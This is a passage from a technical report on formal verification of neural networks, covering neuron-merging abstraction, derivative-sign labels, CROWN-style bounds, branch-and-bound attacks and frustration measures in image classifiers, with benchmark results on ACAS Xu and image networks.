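Merging never removes an adversarial example, because any input with a positive margin on the original network also has one on the small network. But it can add false ones. The loop takes its candidates from the small network, which distorts the original, so they may lie where the original is far from changing its decision.

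The spurious counterexample helps to choose which merge to undo. Suppose the property says that the output of the three-neuron network never exceeds 40. At $(1, 0)$, the network with all three neurons merged outputs 48, while the original outputs 28. For each original neuron, Elboher and colleagues multiply the change that merging made to an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value at that input, and take the largest product. This is $3 \cdot 3 = 9$ for $v_1$, $2 \cdot 2 = 4$ for $v_3$ and 0 for $v_2$, so they separate $v_1$ from the others. The output falls to $8 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 1 = 36$, which is below 40, so $(1, 0)$ is no longer a counterexample. Like Chauhan and colleagues' objective $Q$, this measure doesn't include the outgoing weights, so it can be largest for a neuron that hardly affects the output.

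The loop always ends if every call to the verifier ends, because after enough refinements no merges remain. In the worst case, checking the smaller networks doesn't settle the question, and the verifier must then check a network with up to four times as many hidden neurons as the original.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues combined the loop with Marabou and allowed 20 hours per query. They first compared starting with as much merging as possible against stopping the initial merging as soon as one of a set of sample inputs became a counterexample. Full merging was almost always faster, though they had expected the more cautious start to do better. In the runs with full merging that finished, the last network had 268.8 neurons on average, 13% fewer than the original 310 (including inputs and outputs).

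They then compared the loop, starting from full merging, with plain Marabou on two sets of queries. The first set checks whether each network outputs "clear of conflict" for distant intruders. The second checks whether changing each input by up to 0.1 can make the runner-up advisory replace the winner. The median times cover only the queries that both tools solved.

| | 90 clear-of-conflict queries | 900 robustness queries |
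|---|---|---|
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by plain Marabou | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time, plain Marabou | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of last network | 385 | 104.4 |

On the clear-of-conflict queries, the last networks were larger on average than the original, but the loop was still about 60 times faster at the median. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were easier to check because many of the original neurons were still merged.

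Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later found in *CLEVEREST* that the property holds in all 90 clear-of-conflict queries, while almost all of the 900 robustness queries have adversarial examples. The left column therefore measures proofs, and the right column mostly measures the search for adversarial examples. Merging made that search far faster in the typical case but less reliable, as it left 95 queries unsolved, compared with Marabou's 7.

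The small final size of 104.4 neurons may reflect easy queries rather than redundant neurons. If adversarial examples fill much of a box, even a crude copy of the network can lead to a real adversarial example. Elboher and colleagues instead took the small size as a sign that the networks contain many unneeded neurons.

### Fewer copies and a second way to shrink

Liu and colleagues showed that neurons can be merged using only their inc and dec labels, without sorting them by the sign of their outgoing weights. An inc neuron can have only positive weights to inc neurons and only negative weights to dec neurons. Two inc neurons therefore never have weights of opposite sign to the same target, and merging them produces another inc neuron. As a result, Liu and colleagues' preprocessing at most doubles the network, and full merging would leave at most two neurons per layer.

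The tool NARv can also remove a neuron with the Freeze operation, which replaces the neuron with a constant bound and folds that constant into the biases of the next layer. In one example, the original output is 5, merging two neurons raises it to 15, and freezing one of them raises it only to 7. NARv estimates how much accuracy each option would lose and picks the one that loses less.

Liu and colleagues also noticed that the order of merges in neighbouring layers affects the resulting weights. Suppose that inc neurons $a$ and $b$ feed inc neurons $p$ and $q$, with weight 1 from $a$ to $p$ and from $b$ to $q$, and 0 otherwise. Merging $p$ and $q$ first gives both $a$ and $b$ a weight of 1 to the new neuron, and merging $a$ and $b$ then adds these weights to give 2. If $a$ and $b$ are merged first, the new neuron has a weight of 1 to both $p$ and $q$, and merging those takes the maximum,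 which is also 1. NARv records which merges depend on which, so that it can undo them without letting the output drop below the original network's.

They compared NARv with Elboher and colleagues' tool on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each size of box, with a limit of one hour per query. The table gives the number of queries each tool solved.

| Allowed change per input | NARv | Elboher and colleagues, cautious start | Elboher and colleagues, full merging |
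|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 |

NARv's final networks averaged between 210 and 271 hidden neurons, depending on the size of the box. The older tool's final networks averaged between 684 and 887, more than twice the original 300. On these queries, full merging did worse than the cautious start, although Elboher and colleagues had found the opposite.

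This test didn't include plain Marabou, so we can't tell from it whether NARv improves on ordinary verification for ACAS Xu. Liu and colleagues compared the two on image networks, with a limit of ten hours. Merging saved time on hard queries but could add time on easy ones. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, NARv solved 20 of 25 queries and Marabou 7. With changes of up to 0.02, both solved all 25, but NARv took 100 seconds on average and Marabou 60. On a network for small colour photographs, with changes of up to 0.004, NARv solved 7 of 12 queries and Marabou none.

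### Reusing earlier results

After each refinement, the loop starts verification from scratch, although the new network is almost the same as the last. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) describes a way to reuse some of the earlier results. Suppose the verifier has shown that the small network has no counterexample in which a certain merged inc neuron is active. When a refinement splits that neuron into its two original neurons, the verifier can skip every case in which both are active.

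The merge rule also seems to let the verifier skip the cases in which only one of the two original neurons is active. The sum inside the merged neuron is at least as high as the sum inside either original, so if either is active, the merged neuron is too.

Both versions apply only when the verifier has made the same choices in both searches about neurons in the same and earlier layers, and has already set every later inc neuron to active and every later dec neuron to inactive. They also require changes to the verifier's code, whereas the basic loop works with any complete verifier.

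The gains were modest. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, timeouts fell from 125 to 102. The verifier visited 21.5% fewer search states, but the average number visited was already only about seven, and keeping track of the old results took nearly a tenth of the running time.

### Raising the threshold

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, tried to prevent spurious counterexamples by changing the property along with the network. In their example, an input $x$ between 20 and 21 feeds two inc neurons with the values $10x$ and $x$, and the output is

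$$3 \cdot 10x + 4 \cdot x = 34x.$$

The output must not exceed 800, and its true maximum is 714. Merging the two neurons gives $7 \cdot 10x = 70x$, which is at least 1,400 on the interval, so every input there is a spurious counterexample. Merging adds at least $1{,}400 - 714 = 686$ to the output at every input, so Cohen and colleagues raise the threshold for the merged network by 686, to 1,486. The merged output never exceeds 1,470, so the verifier can prove the property without refinement.

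However, the bound of 714 was already below 800, which proves the property without the merged network. The same is true whenever this method produces a proof with a raised threshold. Let $U$ be the upper bound on the original output, $L$ the lower bound on the merged output and $c$ the threshold. The raised threshold is $c + L - U$. Since the merged output is never below $L$, it can stay within the raised threshold only if

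$$L \le c + L - U, \quad\text{that is,}\quad U \le c,$$

and then $U$ alone proves the property. To gain anything more, one would have to bound the difference between the two networks at the same input, rather than bounding each output separately.

Cohen and colleagues nevertheless report a large improvement. Across ACAS Xu and three digit classifiers, their tool finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for the plain loop. On ACAS Xu alone, it finished 851, compared with 397 for the plain loop. With simple interval bounds, their tool also finished 397 ACAS Xu queries, so the gain on ACAS Xu appeared only with tighter bounds.

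Their explanation for the gain, the raised threshold, is doubtful on ACAS Xu. They used Elboher and colleagues' robustness properties, and Zhao and colleagues found adversarial examples for almost all of those queries. When a query has an adversarial example, $U$ must be above $c$. If the threshold rises at all, the merged output then exceeds both the old and the new threshold at every input, so raising the threshold excludes nothing. The plain loop also timed out unusually often in this test, on 501 queries, compared with 116 in the tests of residual reasoning, which had the same time limit and number of robustness queries. Cohen and colleagues note that slight changes to a query can greatly change a solver's search path, which may account for part of the gap.

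### Adversarial attacks inside the loop

To reduce calls to the verifier, Zhao and colleagues' tool first runs a quick attack, projected gradient descent, on the small network. If the attack finds a spurious counterexample, the tool refines the network and attacks again. It calls the verifier only when the attack fails.

An attack can therefore speed up a proof, even though it can't prove anything itself. With a limit of three hours per query, the new tool proved 62 of the 90 clear-of-conflict properties, while Elboher and colleagues' tool solved 41. On average, an attack took 0.26 seconds and a call to the verifier took about 1,007 seconds. The new tool called the verifier an average of once per query, the minimum for a proof, while the older tool called it 2.24 times.

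Zhao and colleagues also run the attack while they build the first small network, starting before any merging, and stop merging when it finds a counterexample. If the first attack succeeds, the tool merges nothing and can return a real adversarial example from the unmerged network. The tool solved 877 of the 900 robustness queries, most of them without calling the verifier. Much of its success at finding adversarial examples therefore probably comes from an ordinary gradient attack rather than from the labels.

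Their tests also exposed faulty proofs. On 28 of the 90 clear-of-conflict queries, Elboher and colleagues' tool declared a small network safe although it had counterexamples. Some of the developers of that tool and of Marabou confirmed the problem and traced it to networks with both very large and very small weights. Merging can create such networks because it adds up outgoing weights. The original networks did satisfy the properties, so the final answers were correct despite the faulty proofs. The 58 queries that Elboher and colleagues solved in 2020 came from the same set, so some of those results may also rest on faulty proofs.

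### Refinement without the labels

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, address this kind of error with proofs that an independent program can check. One part of the proof shows that the small network is safe, and the other shows that its possible outputs include the original's. They had not yet implemented the method. They merge neurons that have similar bounds, rather than neurons that have the same label. In their example, three neurons have values in the intervals $[0, 0]$, $[0, 0]$ and $[0.09, 0.11]$, and outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5. The small network drops all three and lets the bias of the next neuron vary by their total contribution, between −0.55 and −0.45. Because this approach bounds the error in both directions, it works whether a neuron raises or lowers the output, and mixed neurons don't have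 to be split first.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merged networks to find explanations. An explanation is a set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the decision however the other inputs vary within a given range. Each refined network merges only neurons that were merged in the previous version, so it is at least as accurate as that version.

Other verifiers keep the whole network and refine the problem by splitting it into cases. This approach, called branch and bound, splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases whenever approximate bounds lead to a spurious counterexample. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the state of the art. Fukuda and colleagues first visit the cases most likely to contain a real counterexample, judging by how far the bound is from a proof and how many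 ReLU states are already fixed. This made verification up to 24.7 times faster than the baselines on a set of colour photographs.

The spurious counterexample can also help to choose which ReLU to branch on, as in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026). This method favours neurons that strongly affect the bound and whose approximation is loose in a way that further optimisation can't correct. It measures a neuron's effect with the coefficients of the approximate bound, not the original network's gradient at the counterexample, because it has to repair the approximation.

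## Signs computed near a single input

A neuron that is mixed over all possible inputs can still move the margin in only one direction within a small box. In the running example, $x_3$ is mixed because it raises both $h_1$ and $h_2$. Suppose each input may move by only 0.1 from its starting value of 0.5. The sum inside $h_2$ then stays between 1 and 2, so $h_2$ is always active, as is $h_1$. Each unit increase in $x_3$ adds 2 to the margin through $h_1$ and subtracts 4 through $h_2$. The slope is therefore −2 everywhere in the box, so $x_3$ is dec there.

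The endpoint argument still works with such a local label, because it only moves inputs within the box. The margin is largest at the corner $(0.6, 0.4, 0.4)$, where it is −0.85, so one forward pass proves that the box contains no adversarial example for this rival. The same reasoning works as long as $h_2$ can't switch off, which holds for changes up to 0.3 per input. Adversarial examples appear once the allowed change exceeds one third.

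Local labels are possible because a ReLU that doesn't switch within the box has a fixed slope. If it is inactive throughout the box, its slope is 0 and paths through it contribute nothing. If it is active throughout, its slope is 1, so we can add up the effects of opposing paths. Most ReLUs don't switch in a small box, as Tjeng and colleagues found for a digit classifier.

In a larger box, we can cut an input's interval into pieces. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, $h_2$ switches on at $x_3 = 0.25$, so $x_3$ is inc below that value and dec above it. If we cut the interval there, we set $x_3$ to its upper limit in the lower piece and its lower limit in the upper piece. Both limits are 0.25, where the margin reaches its true maximum of 0.25.

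### Bounding the derivatives

To use local labels, a verifier has to know that a derivative keeps its sign over the whole box. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, built such a test into their verifier ReluVal. It takes two passes:

1. A forward pass bounds the sum inside each ReLU. The ReLU's slope gets the interval $[0,0]$ if it is always inactive, $[1,1]$ if it is always active, and $[0,1]$ if it might switch.
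2. A backward pass multiplies these intervals by the weights and adds them up, which gives an interval for the derivative with respect to each input.

Over the full box of the running example, $h_1$ has the slope interval $[1,1]$ and $h_2$ has $[0,1]$. The derivatives of the margin are therefore

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_1} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_2} \in [-1, 0], \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_3} \in 2 - 4\,[0,1] = [-2, 2].$$

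The test shows that $x_1$ is inc and $x_2$ is dec, but it is inconclusive for $x_3$. The labelling pass gives the same results, and is the special case of this test in which every ReLU has the slope interval $[0,1]$. In that case, an input's derivative interval extends below zero exactly when the input has a negative path, and above zero exactly when it has a positive one. Knowing that some ReLUs can't switch can add labels but can't remove any.

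One of the examples in the ReluVal paper shows how much this can add. A small network takes the distance $x$ to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach $y$, between 1 and 5. Its output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 3y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y),$$

and the task is to prove that it stays below 20. Both inputs have a positive and a negative path, so the labelling pass calls both mixed. But neither ReLU can switch off in this box, so the output is $x + 2y$, both inputs are inc, and the maximum is 16. Plain interval bounds give 22, which is too loose to prove the property.

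When a derivative has a constant sign, ReluVal replaces the input's interval with its two endpoints. It keeps both because it needs to find the lowest output as well as the highest. Finding the maximum of a margin requires only one endpoint.

The paper states this rule for each output separately, which is correct when a property limits a single output. When a property compares two outputs, we need the derivative of their difference. In the running example, neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ decreases as $x_3$ increases, but with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the margin is negative at both ends of the interval for $x_3$ and positive at $x_3 = 0.25$.

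If ReluVal can't settle a property, it bisects the box and tries again on each half. Wang and colleagues measured how much three of its components reduced the depth of this bisection and the running time:

| Component | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals (bounds written as formulas in the inputs) | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Bisecting the most influential input first | 10.85% | 96.04% |
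| Fixing inputs with a constant sign | 0.497% | 16.91% |

The sign test reduced the greatest depth by even less, 0.325%. It was by far the least useful of the three, but it still saved a noticeable amount of time, perhaps because each extra level can double the number of boxes.

A likely reason is that the sign test mostly succeeds in boxes where it no longer helps ReluVal. In a large box, many ReLUs might switch, and most derivative intervals contain zero, so the test can't determine a sign. In a very small box, no ReLU can switch, so the symbolic intervals are already exact. The test can help only in boxes of intermediate size, where some ReLUs might switch but too few to reverse the derivative's sign.

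### When a slope has both signs

An input with a derivative interval like $[-0.1, 3]$ is nearly inc, and it would be wasteful to treat it like one that pushes equally hard in both directions. Meyer's method, one of the decomposition functions described earlier, takes advantage of this. It picks a limit for each input according to the midpoint of its derivative interval and then adds a correction:

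$$m(x) \;\le\; m(\text{chosen corner}) + \sum_j r_j\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the width of input $j$'s interval and $r_j$ is the steepest slope it might have in the wrong direction. An input with a constant sign has $r_j = 0$ and adds nothing. With the interval $[-0.1, 3]$ and a width of 0.2, the correction is only 0.02.

For $x_3$ in the running example, the midpoint is zero, so the method allows either limit. The upper limit gives a bound of $-1.25 + 2 = 0.75$, and the lower limit gives $-0.25 + 2 = 1.75$. Both are valid upper bounds on the true maximum of 0.25. The corner is a real input, so an attack can test it without extra work, although neither choice is adversarial here.

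Bounds on derivatives also extend the idea to activation functions that sometimes decrease. One of Meyer's examples is SiLU, $v/(1+e^{-v})$, which falls until $v$ is about −1.28 and rises after that. As with GELU, the signs of the weights alone don't determine a label. But if a neuron's sum stays above −1.28 throughout the box, the activation's slope is never negative there, and signs pass through the neuron as they do through a ReLU.

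### Gradient steps as labels read at one point

The fast gradient sign method in effect treats the sign of each derivative at the starting point as a label for the whole box.

At the start of the running example, both ReLUs are active, and the derivatives of the margin are 1, −1 and −2. A full step of 0.5 therefore goes to $(1, 0, 0)$, where the margin is −0.25 and the attack fails. The signs for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correct everywhere in the box, but the sign for $x_3$ becomes wrong as soon as $h_2$ switches off.

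Smaller steps can correct this, because they read the signs again at each new point. With steps of 0.2:

| Point | Margin | Signs of the derivatives there |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | +, −, − |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) | −0.45 | +, −, − |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.15 | +, 0, + |
| (1, 0.1, 0.3) | +0.05 | adversarial |

After the second step, $h_2$ is inactive, so the sign for $x_3$ reverses and the third step succeeds. If the attack continued, $x_3$ would keep alternating between 0.1 and 0.3 without reaching the best value, 0.25. Projected gradient descent works this way, but it uses the gradient of a training loss instead of the gradient of the margin.

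That difference matters when there are several rivals. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the margins. With two classes, it has the same signs as the single margin's gradient. With more classes, an input that helps one rival and hurts another may get a sign that suits neither search.

If no input is mixed, one full step along the margin's gradient is optimal, provided no derivative is zero at the start. Each derivative then has the sign its label predicts, so the step goes to exactly the corner that the labels choose. A zero derivative gives no direction, although the label still does. Take a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 with the margin

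$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.6) - 0.1.$$

At $x = 0.5$ the ReLU is inactive and the derivative is zero, so a gradient attack does not move. The labelling pass marks $x$ as inc and moves it to 1, where the margin is 0.3.

Gradient signs still work well on networks where every input is mixed, because they don't all have to be right. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the one-step attack with a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $a$. Moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\varepsilon a n$. With random directions, most of the changes cancel, and if the weights are equally large the typical total is only about $\varepsilon a \sqrt{n}$, which is 28 times less for a digit image with 784 pixels. With the same equally large weights, getting three quarters of the signs right would still change the sum by half the maximum.

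ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so errors have few chances to average out, and the starting point can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues ran a gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner on 40 ACAS Xu instances that contain violations. The attack found violations in 6 instances when run from 10 random starting points and in 24 when run from 50. ReluVal found violations in all 40. The basic gradient attack in the 2026 competition did much better, so the earlier result may be due as much to that particular attack as to gradients.

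### Signs in linear bounds

Many current verifiers compute a sign for every neuron as part of their bounds. CROWN-style verifiers, named for the method behind α,β-CROWN, use a linear relaxation, as does *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). Like the preimage bounds described earlier, they bound each ReLU that might switch with one line above it and one below. The sign determines which line they use at each neuron.

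To find an upper bound on the margin, such a verifier works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. The weight of each neuron is its coefficient.
2. Replace a neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
3. Substitute the previous layer's neurons and collect terms, so that each of them has a single net coefficient.
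4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

A positive coefficient serves as an inc label and a negative one as a dec label. No neuron is mixed, because step 3 adds up the opposing paths before the verifier chooses a line.

Suppose that $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, where $s$ lies between −1 and 1, and that the margin is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(3v + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v + 1).$$

If we split $v$ into an inc copy set to 1 and a dec copy set to 0, the bound is $4 - 1 = 3$. A CROWN-type verifier detects that both outer ReLUs are always active and gives $v$ the net coefficient $3 - 1 = 2$. It therefore uses the upper line, $v \le (s+1)/2$, which gives a bound of $s + 1$. This is at most 2, which is the true maximum.

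ReluVal's symbolic intervals would give 3 here. They work forwards and keep separate upper and lower formulas for each neuron. To compute a neuron's upper formula, they use the previous layer's upper formulas for positive weights and its lower formulas for negative weights. Once a ReLU might switch, its upper and lower formulas differ, so opposing paths through it no longer fully cancel.

An input's net coefficient never contradicts its inc or dec label. None of the lines slopes downwards, so each path contributes either zero or a value with the path's sign, and an input whose paths are all positive can't have a negative coefficient. A verifier of this kind therefore already moves labelled inputs in the right direction, except where a coefficient is zero, so a separate labelling pass would add little.

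The finished bound is a linear function of the inputs, so its maximum over the box is at the corner given by the signs of its coefficients. That corner is a natural candidate for an adversarial example. When a bound fails to prove safety, verifiers run the original network on the candidate to check whether it is an actual adversarial example, as Fukuda and colleagues describe.

In the running example, only $h_2$ might switch. Its coefficient is −1, so the verifier uses the lower line, whose slope $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The bound is

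$$m \le x_1 - \alpha x_2 + (2 - 4\alpha)\,x_3 + \alpha - 1.25.$$

With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, different slopes send $x_3$ to different places:

| $\alpha$ | Coefficient of $x_3$ | Upper bound | Candidate for $x_3$ | True margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | −1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | any value | −1.25 to 0.25 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |

The middle row has the tightest possible bound, equal to the true maximum, but it is the only row that gives no direction for $x_3$. This is unavoidable when the best value lies inside the interval, because a bound with a slope there would exceed the true maximum nearby. Tightening a verifier's bounds can therefore remove the direction that an attack needs.

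One way to recover it is to start an ordinary attack from the candidate, as α,β-CROWN does by running projected gradient descent from the solutions its bounds produce. The other is to split $h_2$ into its active and inactive cases, which here has the same effect as cutting the interval at 0.25.

### Attacks that search over ReLU states

In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned this second remedy into an attack, BaB-Attack. It searches over combinations of ReLU states, rather than over inputs, for one that contains an adversarial example. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) had already proposed an attack that optimises directly over the network's linear regions. BaB-Attack adds bounds to choose which combinations to search.

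Each ReLU state that the search fixes removes some uncertainty about signs. Once all the states are fixed, a linear programming solver can find the highest margin among the inputs that produce them.

The attack has two parts that run at the same time. The first starts with no ReLU fixed and works down a tree of cases. In each round, it tries every combination of states for several more ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN computes a bound for each case. The attack discards the cases that the bounds prove safe and continues from a random selection of the rest, favouring those with the least safe bounds. Before all the ReLUs are fixed, it passes the most promising cases to a mixed integer programming solver.

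The second part starts from near misses, which are inputs that almost change the network's decision, found by attacks that take little compute. If a ReLU is active at some near misses and inactive at others, the second part leaves it free. It fixes the other ReLUs to their states at one of the near misses, then uses the solver to find the best input with those states fixed. The first part uses the same near misses in the opposite way, by fixing ReLUs that have the same state at nearly all of them.

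Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on images for which other attacks had found no adversarial examples, but which the verifier α,β-CROWN had failed to prove safe. The other attacks were AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and two strong versions of projected gradient descent, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. There were 3,200 such images across six small networks for digits and colour photographs.

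BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 images. A solver working on the whole problem, with the same limit of one hour per image, succeeded on 56. The best of six other attacks that search among the inputs succeeded on 7. On the digit network with the most hard images, BaB-Attack averaged 167 seconds when it succeeded, while the solver averaged 2,210 seconds. The other 3,112 images remain undecided, and many of them may have no adversarial example.

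Tests with parts of the attack removed show how much those parts helped. On one digit network, the tree search found 8 adversarial examples with random choices and 16 with choices guided by the bounds. Adding the search around near misses raised this to 20. On the harder digit network, the guided search found only 6, and adding the search around near misses raised this to 31. Bounds on partly fixed cases gave some useful direction, but on the harder network, starting from an input that was already close to being adversarial helped much more.

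The attack can take minutes per image, while a gradient attack takes seconds, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for inputs on which simpler attacks fail. Zhang says in the conference talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that the attack became part of α,β-CROWN.

Later work uses the search for adversarial examples to choose the order in which a verifier checks cases. ABONN, a 2025 verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, tests the candidate input that the bounds produce in each case it visits, and stops as soon as one is a real adversarial example. It follows the most promising branches but also spends some time on rarely visited ones, in case the bounds are misleading. If it finds no adversarial example, it can still finish the proof, because it changes only the order of the cases. On images of digits, it was up to 15.2 times faster than existing verifiers.

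### Signed scores for neurons in image attacks

Researchers who attack image classifiers have also given individual neurons signed scores, without trying to guarantee anything about a box. The simplest case is the last hidden layer, where every neuron has a known direction for a given rival. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, calculated how far each of these neurons would have to move, on its own, to bring the margin to zero:

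$$\Delta_i = \frac{-m(x)}{w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the neuron's weight to the margin. If the margin is −2, a neuron with weight 0.5 has to rise by 4, and one with weight −1 has to fall by 2. The sign is the neuron's label, and a small absolute value means that the neuron is sensitive.

They then looked for inputs that would produce the required change in a single neuron's effect. On an ordinary classifier of small colour photographs, attacking only the most sensitive neuron succeeded for 34.1% of images. When they tried the 16 most sensitive neurons one at a time, at least one attack succeeded for 99.9% of images, the same as for projected gradient descent. On a network they had trained to have less sensitive neurons, the 16 attempts succeeded for 66.9% of images and projected gradient descent for 49.5%, so the gradient attack had overstated how safe that network was.

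In earlier layers, most neurons are mixed, and a score has to combine their opposing effects. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, did this with average gradients. They make 30 copies of an image, drop a random 30% of the pixels from each, and compute how the score of the correct class responds to every neuron in a middle layer. The average response $\bar\Delta_k$ becomes the neuron's weight, and the attack changes the image to minimise

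$$L(x) = \sum_k \bar\Delta_k\, f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the value of neuron $k$. Neurons with positive weights should fall and those with negative weights should rise.

This has the same form as Chauhan and colleagues' objective $Q$, but uses measured weights instead of equal ones. Each neuron also has a single net weight, so a mixed neuron no longer cancels itself out.

This attack, however, aims to use one network to create images that mislead another network whose weights the attacker doesn't know. Averaging over damaged copies is meant to remove responses specific to the first network. In tests on photographs, the attack raised the success rate against other ordinary networks by 9.5% on average, and by 12.8% against networks trained to resist attacks.

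Some of this gain seems to come from the signs. An older attack moves the middle layer as far as possible from its original values, in any direction. With Inception-v3 as the known network and Inception-v4 as the target, the older attack succeeded for 60.3% of images and the signed attack for 83.5%. On the known network itself, the signed attack did worse than a standard attack on the output, succeeding for 98.3% of images compared with 100%. On another network, the figures were 89.2% and 99.3%. When we know all the weights, as in the rest of this report, the gradient of the output is the better guide.

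The neuron attribution-based attack of Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, changes how the weights are averaged. It averages gradients over 30 images on a straight line from a black image to the original, then multiplies each average by the neuron's change in value along that line. The product estimates how much the neuron contributes to the output. The objective can give positive and negative contributions different importance:

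$$\sum_{A_k \ge 0} f_p(A_k) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{A_k < 0} f_n(-A_k),$$

where $A_k$ is the contribution of neuron $k$, and $f_p$ and $f_n$ can emphasise large or small contributions. The best results came from $\gamma = 1$ and from functions that leave the contributions unchanged. It is therefore as useful to raise the neurons that count against the correct class as to lower those that support it.

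With those settings, the objective is the sum of all the contributions. Apart from a constant, this is again a weighted sum of neuron values, so the two attacks differ only in how they average the gradients. The newer averaging method helped most against defended networks. With Inception-v3 as the known network, it raised the success rate against one defended network from 36.1% to 50.5%, but against the undefended Inception-v4 only from 83.2% to 85.0%.

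Later work kept the signed scores but changed how they were computed. *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the straight line with a curved path that an attack produces. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) combines averaged gradients for the original class with those for a chosen wrong class, so that the attack moves away from the original class and towards the wrong one. This brings the weights closer to the derivatives of a margin, which always involves both classes.

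More recently, *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) got strong results without using signs. Nakka and Alahi noticed that an earlier attack on a whole layer had left about 83% of the layer's 512 neurons almost unchanged, so they trained separate image generators, each trained to move one neuron as far as possible from its original value in either direction. A single attempt changed the decisions of 16 convolutional networks for 84.0% of images on average, compared with 71.5% for the best earlier generator. On seven transformers, the figures were 25.0% and 18.9%. None of the four generators in the comparison weights neurons by the sign of their effect, so it remains unclear whether signed scores would improve this kind of attack.

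## Measurements on trained networks and on networks built to be monotone

In a dense network with random signs, almost every neuron is mixed. Training changes the signs, so those in trained networks might agree more often than random signs would. Wendin and colleagues tested this on seven image classifiers. Their measure counts partial agreement, whereas the labelling pass marks a neuron as mixed if even one edge conflicts.

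### Structural balance and frustration

The network is structurally balanced if we can give every neuron, including the inputs and outputs, a sign $s_i$ of +1 or −1 so that positive edges join neurons with the same sign and negative edges join neurons with opposite signs. This is possible exactly when every loop, ignoring edge direction, has an even number of negative edges.

For a network that ends in a single margin, structural balance means that no neuron is mixed, so inc neurons get +1 and dec neurons get −1. With several outputs, balance is stricter. For example, if one score is $x_1 + x_2$ and another is $x_1 - x_2$, both inputs have a known effect on each score, but the network is not balanced because the loop through both inputs and both scores has one negative edge.

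Frustration measures how far a network is from balance. It is the smallest share of the total edge weight that fails to fit, over all choices of signs:

$$\epsilon = \min_{s} \frac{\sum_{i,j} \big(|A_{ij}| - s_i A_{ij} s_j\big)}{2\sum_{i,j} |A_{ij}|},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. An edge that fits adds nothing to the numerator, and one that doesn't adds twice its size. If we chose the signs at random, each edge would fail to fit half the time, so the minimum can never be above 0.5.

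The running example has $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_3)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 4x_3 - 1)$ and the margin $h_1 - h_2 - 1.25$. The absolute values of its weights add up to 10. The loop from $x_3$ through $h_1$, the margin and $h_2$ has one negative edge, so no assignment of signs to its nodes can fit all four edges. The smallest edges in the loop are the two into the margin, each of size 1. Leaving out either one is enough, so the frustration is $1/10 = 0.1$.

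Although this is low, the best signs are a poor guide to how the inputs affect the margin. If we give up the edge from $h_2$, all the signs are +1, which wrongly implies that raising $x_2$ raises the margin. If we give up the edge from $h_1$ instead, the signs wrongly imply that raising $x_1$ lowers it. The labelling pass labels both inputs correctly because it never gives up an edge.

Frustration also depends on how we scale the network's weights. If we multiply the incoming weights and biases of both hidden neurons by 10 and divide their outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but its frustration falls from 0.1 to about 0.001. A frustration value therefore means little until we compare it with the value for a similar network.

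### Frustration in seven image classifiers

Wendin and colleagues studied publicly available convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs: ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet, ResNet18, and two versions each of AlexNet and GoogLeNet. If each use of a shared weight is counted as a separate edge, these networks have 0.7 to 4.8 million neurons and up to 2.8 billion edges.

Finding the best signs is NP-hard, so they used a greedy search that repeatedly flips the sign of the neuron whose edges fit worst, until no single flip helps. They ran the search 80 times per network from different starting signs and kept the lowest frustration they found, so the true value may be somewhat lower.

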